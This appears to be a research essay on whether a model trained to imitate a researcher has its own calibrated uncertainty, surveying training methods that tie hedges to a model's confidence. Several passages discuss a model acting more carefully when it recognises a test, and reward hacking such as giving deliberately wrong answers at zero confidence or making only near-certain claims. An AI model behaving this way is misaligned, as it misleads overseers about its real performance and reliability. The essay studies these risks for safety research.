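Kumaran and colleagues tested directly whether a model uses its confidence to decide when to abstain. Steering Gemma 3 from low to high confidence cut its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. This is strong evidence that something in the steering direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers defined the direction by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain, so a change in abstention was partly built into the test.

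The activations of a model that imitates a researcher may represent what the researcher would have doubted, which would predict the model's hedges just as well as its own doubt would. Reading the activations on questions where only the model or only the researcher has good reason to doubt would help tell the two kinds of doubt apart.

### Which kind of failure is it?

The tests can disagree, and the pattern of disagreement indicates what is wrong. The last column of the table lists predictions about the model's internals, which no one has yet confirmed in a model that imitates a researcher.

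| Diagnosis | Do hedges follow the evidence? | Do choices follow it? | Expected inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated restraint | Yes | Yes | A signal of weak evidence that affects wording and choices |
| Judgement without expression | No | Yes | A signal that affects choices but not wording |
| Expression without conduct | Yes | No | A signal that affects wording but not choices |
| Unused judgement | No | No | A readable signal that affects neither |
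| Missing judgement | No | No | No readable signal |
| Borrowed doubt | Only where the researcher's grounds match the model's | Probably the same | A signal of what the researcher would doubt |

The models that Wang and colleagues tested come closest to expressing uncertainty without acting on it, though their stated confidence was also often far too high. Miao and Ungar describe something like judgement that a model has but doesn't use. Unused and missing judgement look the same from the outside, so internal evidence is most useful for telling them apart. If the model has an internal signal, a developer can try to connect it to the model's wording and choices. If there is no signal, making the model hedge more will add hedges without improving its judgement. Failing to find a signal is only weak evidence that none exists, because it may take a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

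### What if the model recognises the test?

A model that recognises an evaluation may be more careful in it than in ordinary use. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because people take more care when someone is assessing them and a model that imitates them could learn this from their writing. A test that lists prices and penalties looks especially unlike a normal request from a colleague.

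Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise tests by hiding them in ordinary work. A lab might hold back the second probe result and see whether the model asks for it. It can also present the same case once as an exam question and once as a routine task. If the model is careful only in the exam, its exam results are weak evidence of how it behaves in routine work. Behaving the same way both times is reassuring but not conclusive, since the model may have recognised both as tests.

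### What would "underlying" caution add?

Suppose a model passes every test. It hedges when the evidence is weak, runs further checks when they are useful enough to justify the effort, and drops its caveats when the results come in. One could object that "underlying" caution then means nothing beyond this behaviour, since we credit human researchers with judgement on much the same grounds.

The objection is right that no further inner feeling of doubt is needed, but passing a set of tests is evidence only about similar cases. If a model passes all 300 independent cases, we can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of similar ones. The calculation gives no limit on failures in cases of a different kind. Two models could both pass all 300, one by weighing the evidence and the other by responding to some feature of layout or vocabulary that every weak case happened to share.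 When we say that the first has underlying caution, we predict that it will also be careful when that feature is missing.

If a lab uses an imitator only for routine reports on probes, the prediction may add little to a long and varied test record. The prediction matters much more if the lab wants advice on a kind of model nobody has studied, because the lab cannot yet check those answers. Evidence about how the imitator arrives at its hedges then gives the lab some reason, beyond past scores, to expect the same care.

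## Can training tie a model's hedges to its own uncertainty?

A researcher's papers show where she was unsure, so a developer who wants a model's hedges to express its own doubt needs a training signal that depends on the model. The developer can tell where the model should be unsure from how often it is right or how consistently it repeats an answer. Methods built on such signals have improved hedging on trivia and exam questions, but none of the experiments used a model trained to imitate a researcher.

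### Labels made from the model's own answers

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They sorted the questions into narrow types and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. Each training example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence label, which was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. Human confidence would have been the wrong label because GPT-3 was much worse than people at problems like 2 × 3 × 7 but better than most people on a computer security quiz.

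Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, where its median accuracy was 21%. They then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, where its median accuracy was 65%. The mean squared error of its stated confidence on these questions was 22.0, on a scale where 100 is worst, compared with 34.1 for stating the same confidence every time, though GPT-3 was still underconfident. On multiplication and division, its error was 15.5, no better than the 15.3 for stating the same confidence every time.

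In one version, the labels were words, and arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 evidently learned from the examples how each label related to its accuracy, and the words' ordinary meanings helped little.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, removed the need for known answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds each training example in five steps:

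1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from how many of its other sampled answers contradict it.
4. Look up a hedge for that confidence, such as "possible" for 40–55% or "very likely" for 80–90%.
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge in it.

They did this for ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions, skipping step 2 because the answers were short. They then fine-tuned the model on the results. The table shows how well the models' wording then matched their confidence on new questions from the same set.

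| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to express uncertainty | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The 13B model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of trivia questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a writer who calls every claim a toss-up would get 0.75 on this measure. But the tuned 13B model didn't get its score by repeating one moderate phrase, since it called 34% of its own answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it. The hedge matches the model's confidence, but a careful writer would say that she doesn't know.

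### How this differs from copying a researcher

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning uses the same objective as behaviour cloning, but its hedges depend on the spread of the model's own answers. The model has a much better chance of predicting that spread than the hidden information that partly determines a researcher's hedges. Kang and colleagues likewise got informative "I don't know" answers by using them as the training answers to questions unfamiliar to the model.

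For research reports, though, the method could remove hedges that the evidence requires. If an imitator writes in every report that the probe may work on other models, it is perfectly consistent, so step 4 would replace its "may" with "certain", even though the claim rests on one test.

Developers might avoid this by asking questions whose answers can vary. For example, they could have the model forecast twenty times whether the probe will catch at least 80% of deceptive answers on a second model. If 12 of the 20 forecasts are yes, the table of hedges gives "likely", which at least reflects some doubt about the result. Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual answers, so nobody knows how well this would work.

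### Prompting and rewriting

Prompting takes less compute than training. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) had one model write instructions for another to reflect on its confidence and express it in its answer. They report that the instructions, tested on 14 models and 10 datasets, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to the baseline's in 83% of comparisons.

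Liu and colleagues also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy could make a model's wording less faithful to its own confidence. The two aims conflict when a model consistently makes the same mistake. The head of a lab would want a hedge in that case even though the model is confident, so faithful wording is not enough for her.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and edit its answers afterwards. Their system estimates a confidence μ for each answer and corrects it:

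μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b)

Here logit turns a probability into log-odds and σ turns it back. The system learns w and b from questions with known answers. With w = 1 and b = −1, for instance, 90% becomes 77% and 60% becomes 36%. Three language models, used in place of human readers, rate how much confidence different phrases convey. The system looks up phrases rated close to the corrected confidence, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer.

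Agreement among 20 sampled answers was the most reliable source of μ. With this source, a correction learned from the same dataset as the test questions reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, and one learned from a different dataset reduced it by 30% to 62%. On one set of exam questions, a correction learned from another dataset reduced the error by 62%, compared with 50% for one learned from the same set. Yeh and colleagues explain that a dataset with a strong, consistent bias produces a stronger correction, which helps on other datasets biased in the same direction.

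This suggests that part of the gain comes from shifting the tone of all answers at once. As long as w is positive, the formula never changes which of two claims gets higher confidence. It can stop a report from sounding too sure overall, but it helps a reader pick out the weak claim only if μ was already lower for that claim.

### Why does a scoring rule reward honesty?

Reinforcement learning lets a model state any confidence it likes and then rewards it according to the outcome. The model should earn the most by stating its true chance of being right, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. The Brier score is the best-known example. It penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected penalty is

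p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p. If the probe has a 60% chance of working, a writer who says 60% receives an average penalty of 0.24. The average penalty rises to 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.33 for saying 90%.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards a writer for telling cases apart. Suppose half of a lab's probes have a 90% chance of working and the other half have a 30% chance. Writing "60%" for all of them is calibrated and gives an average score of 0.24. Writing "90%" and "30%" for the right probes lowers the average to 0.15.

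Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right then expects to earn p − p(1 − p) = p², so it earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Other proper scoring rules can make a wrong answer more rewarding. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer honestly given at 60% confidence earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given at 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a rule whose penalty has an upper limit.

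In their main experiment, each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar datasets | Calibration error |
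|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward nearly eliminated calibration error on questions similar to those used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets the error was seven times as large, though still about half its level before training. Stated confidence was only moderately informative on these datasets, since it was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a similar reward and also draws on the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

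Gao noted in 2021 that reinforcement learning pushes a model towards calibration, because being consistently too sure or too hesitant earns less reward. He also warned that a model may find ways to earn reward that its developers did not intend. Deliberately wrong answers under the logarithmic rule are one example. Another could arise in research, where the model chooses which claims to make. If its expected reward for each claim is p², it could make only near-certain claims, such as the probe's score on its own test set, and never say whether the probe would work elsewhere.

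### Rewarding a model for judging itself

The training in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* also rewards a model for knowing how well it has expressed its confidence. The model answers a question several times and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. Its reward depends on how closely these scores match the consistency of its answers, and also on correctness, calibration and format. It then predicts what share of its scores are close to the mark, F<sub>pred</sub>, and the training compares this with the actual share, F<sub>gold</sub>:

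Z = 1 − (F<sub>pred</sub> − F<sub>gold</sub>)²

When an answer's scores are more faithful than the group's average, the training multiplies the credit for that faithfulness by 1 + Z. If the model predicts 90% and the true share is 50%, Z is 0.84, so the credit is multiplied by 1.84 instead of 2. Finally, a separate model replaces the scores with hedges.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one trivia set and tested on ten datasets, including maths problems and science exams. They used a revised measure of faithfulness, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Eikema and colleagues.

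| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Self-assessment prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without Z | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with Z | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, with scores turned into hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

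Self-judgement made a large difference for Qwen and a smaller one for Llama, so the headline gain of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning describes the more favourable case. The prompt raised Qwen's average mainly by raising its score on one science exam from 0.07 to 0.70. Without that exam, the average would have risen only from 0.59 to 0.62.

Of these methods, reinforcement learning with Z has the best evidence of carrying over to unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers replaced the trivia used in training with maths problems or with detecting invented answers, average faithfulness still reached 0.80 or more. But the hedges in the last row come from a second model that reads a score and picks from a list of phrases. Without it, the first model's own hedges might be as habitual as before.

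### Hiding less from the imitator

Developers could also keep imitating the researcher but give the model more of what she knew. Her notes, abandoned drafts and stated reasons for doubt would show, for example, that she hedged because a run had failed. In the invented 90/20 example, an imitator whose cue was right 70% of the time had a likelihood ratio of 1.23, against the researcher's 4.5. If her notes raised the cue's accuracy to 90%, the ratio would be about 2.4, and at 95% about 3.1. The records therefore have to be quite thorough for the imitator's hedges to be nearly as useful as hers.

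What the model learns from the notes depends on whether they serve as input or as text to imitate. If they are input, the model learns to hedge when the notes mention a failed run, but it then needs similar notes for every new experiment. If the model learns to write the notes, it may invent the failed run. A false reason for doubt is arguably worse than a bare "preliminary", because a reader might spend a week looking for the fault it describes. Developers could reduce this risk by training only on reasons that the model can trace to its input.

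A record of why a researcher hedged should include what would resolve the doubt. For example, "Preliminary, because the third run failed, and a rerun with the same settings would show whether that was chance" teaches a model to connect a hedge with an action. An abandoned draft in which the researcher recommended the probe before the run failed can teach something similar.

The other remedy is for the researcher to correct the imitator's own attempts. When Yu and colleagues tried this with a stronger model as the corrector, it avoided the damage done by plain imitation. For hedges, this works only if the corrector ignores what the imitator can't see. Suppose the imitator calls a probe "preliminary" because its files contain one test, and the researcher deletes the word because she remembers two successful replications. Her edit is right about the probe but teaches the imitator to express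 confidence that its files don't support. She should either correct the draft using only the imitator's files or add the replications to them.

### Making an agent record its beliefs

Developers can also require an agent to keep such records of its own work. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a system in which an agent registers each hypothesis with a probability that it is true. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence and stating a reason. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below, and it must give a reason for shelving one it can't test further. Nobody can delete an entry from the log.

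Agents running on GPT-5.5 investigated three open questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favors. One agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, tested it and lowered the probability to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58 and lowered that to 0.18 after further evidence. A call for "more evidence" implies this sort of revision, and here a reader can trace each step.

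On one of the questions, Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent, using three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Under the protocol, a belief update followed evidence 78% of the time. This difference is partly due to the design, because the protocol requires agents to record beliefs in a form that counts as an update, and the planning agent had no tool for doing so. The comparison does not show that the protocol led to better conclusions.

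The agent judged its own evidence, so its caution could have been a formality. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, above the threshold for "supported". Weaker models also used the protocol less fully. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 ran computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

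For an imitator, the log would be most useful for comparison with its report. If the model calls a finding "preliminary" in the report but gives it 0.97 in the log, the hedge is probably stylistic. Human researchers could keep the same kind of log, which would supply the reasons for doubt that their papers leave out.

### What if nobody knows the answer?

Many of these methods need questions with known answers. Lin and colleagues used the answers to compute their labels, Damani and colleagues to assign rewards, and Yeh and colleagues to fit their correction. The metacognitive reward also includes a term for correctness. In alignment research, some questions may have no known answer, such as whether a probe would catch deception in a model that does not exist yet, or whether a definition of deception is the right one.

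Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and self-assessment prompts don't need known answers, but they check a model's hedges only against the model's own uncertainty. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their tuning method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong. This is a bigger problem in alignment than in trivia, because alignment has no answer key to show how often the model's consistent answers are wrong.

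A partial solution is to train on smaller questions that a lab can settle soon. Developers could reward accurate forecasts of whether a result will replicate, how a probe will score on a second model, or which of two methods will do better in next week's experiment. A Brier reward on such forecasts would at least train the model on research evidence rather than trivia. The model would then have to stay calibrated on questions nobody can settle, and the existing results on transfer are mixed. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, calibration got worse on unfamiliar datasets even though those questions also had definite answers. The step from replication forecasts to conceptual questions is probably larger, and no one could score the model's answers to conceptual questions to check whether the training had transferred.

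### Is the result still an imitator?

The case for imitation was that a model would write what a careful researcher would have written, so people could extend some of their trust in her to the model. That no longer holds for a model retrained to report its own uncertainty, which will sometimes write "I have not seen the raw data" where she would have written "preliminary". Cohen and Hutter's safety argument also weakens, because it relies on training the model to be indistinguishable from a person, and the retraining rewards the model for differing from one.

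How much the case weakens depends on the method. Rewriting the hedges in a model's finished output does not change the model. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does change it, but Eikema and colleagues designed the method to keep the same answers in the same proportions, and found little change in them beyond ordinary sampling variation. Reinforcement learning can alter anything that affects the reward. Gao suggested a penalty that would be light when a model corrects its calibration and heavy when it changes in other ways. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model applies equally to both kinds of change, so he did not expect adjusting its strength to be enough.

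Developers could also keep two separate outputs. The imitator would write the report as the researcher would have, hedges included, and a calibrated model would list its own confidence in each main claim beside it. Readers could then see, for example, that the researcher would probably have called a result "preliminary" and that the calibrated model gives it a 35% chance of replicating. This preserves the imitation, but the recommendation still has to come from one of the two models. The imitator's recommendation may not reflect the calibrated model's doubts. If the lab uses the calibrated model's recommendation instead, it is relying on a judgement that the researcher never made, and it needs separate evidence that the judgement is good.
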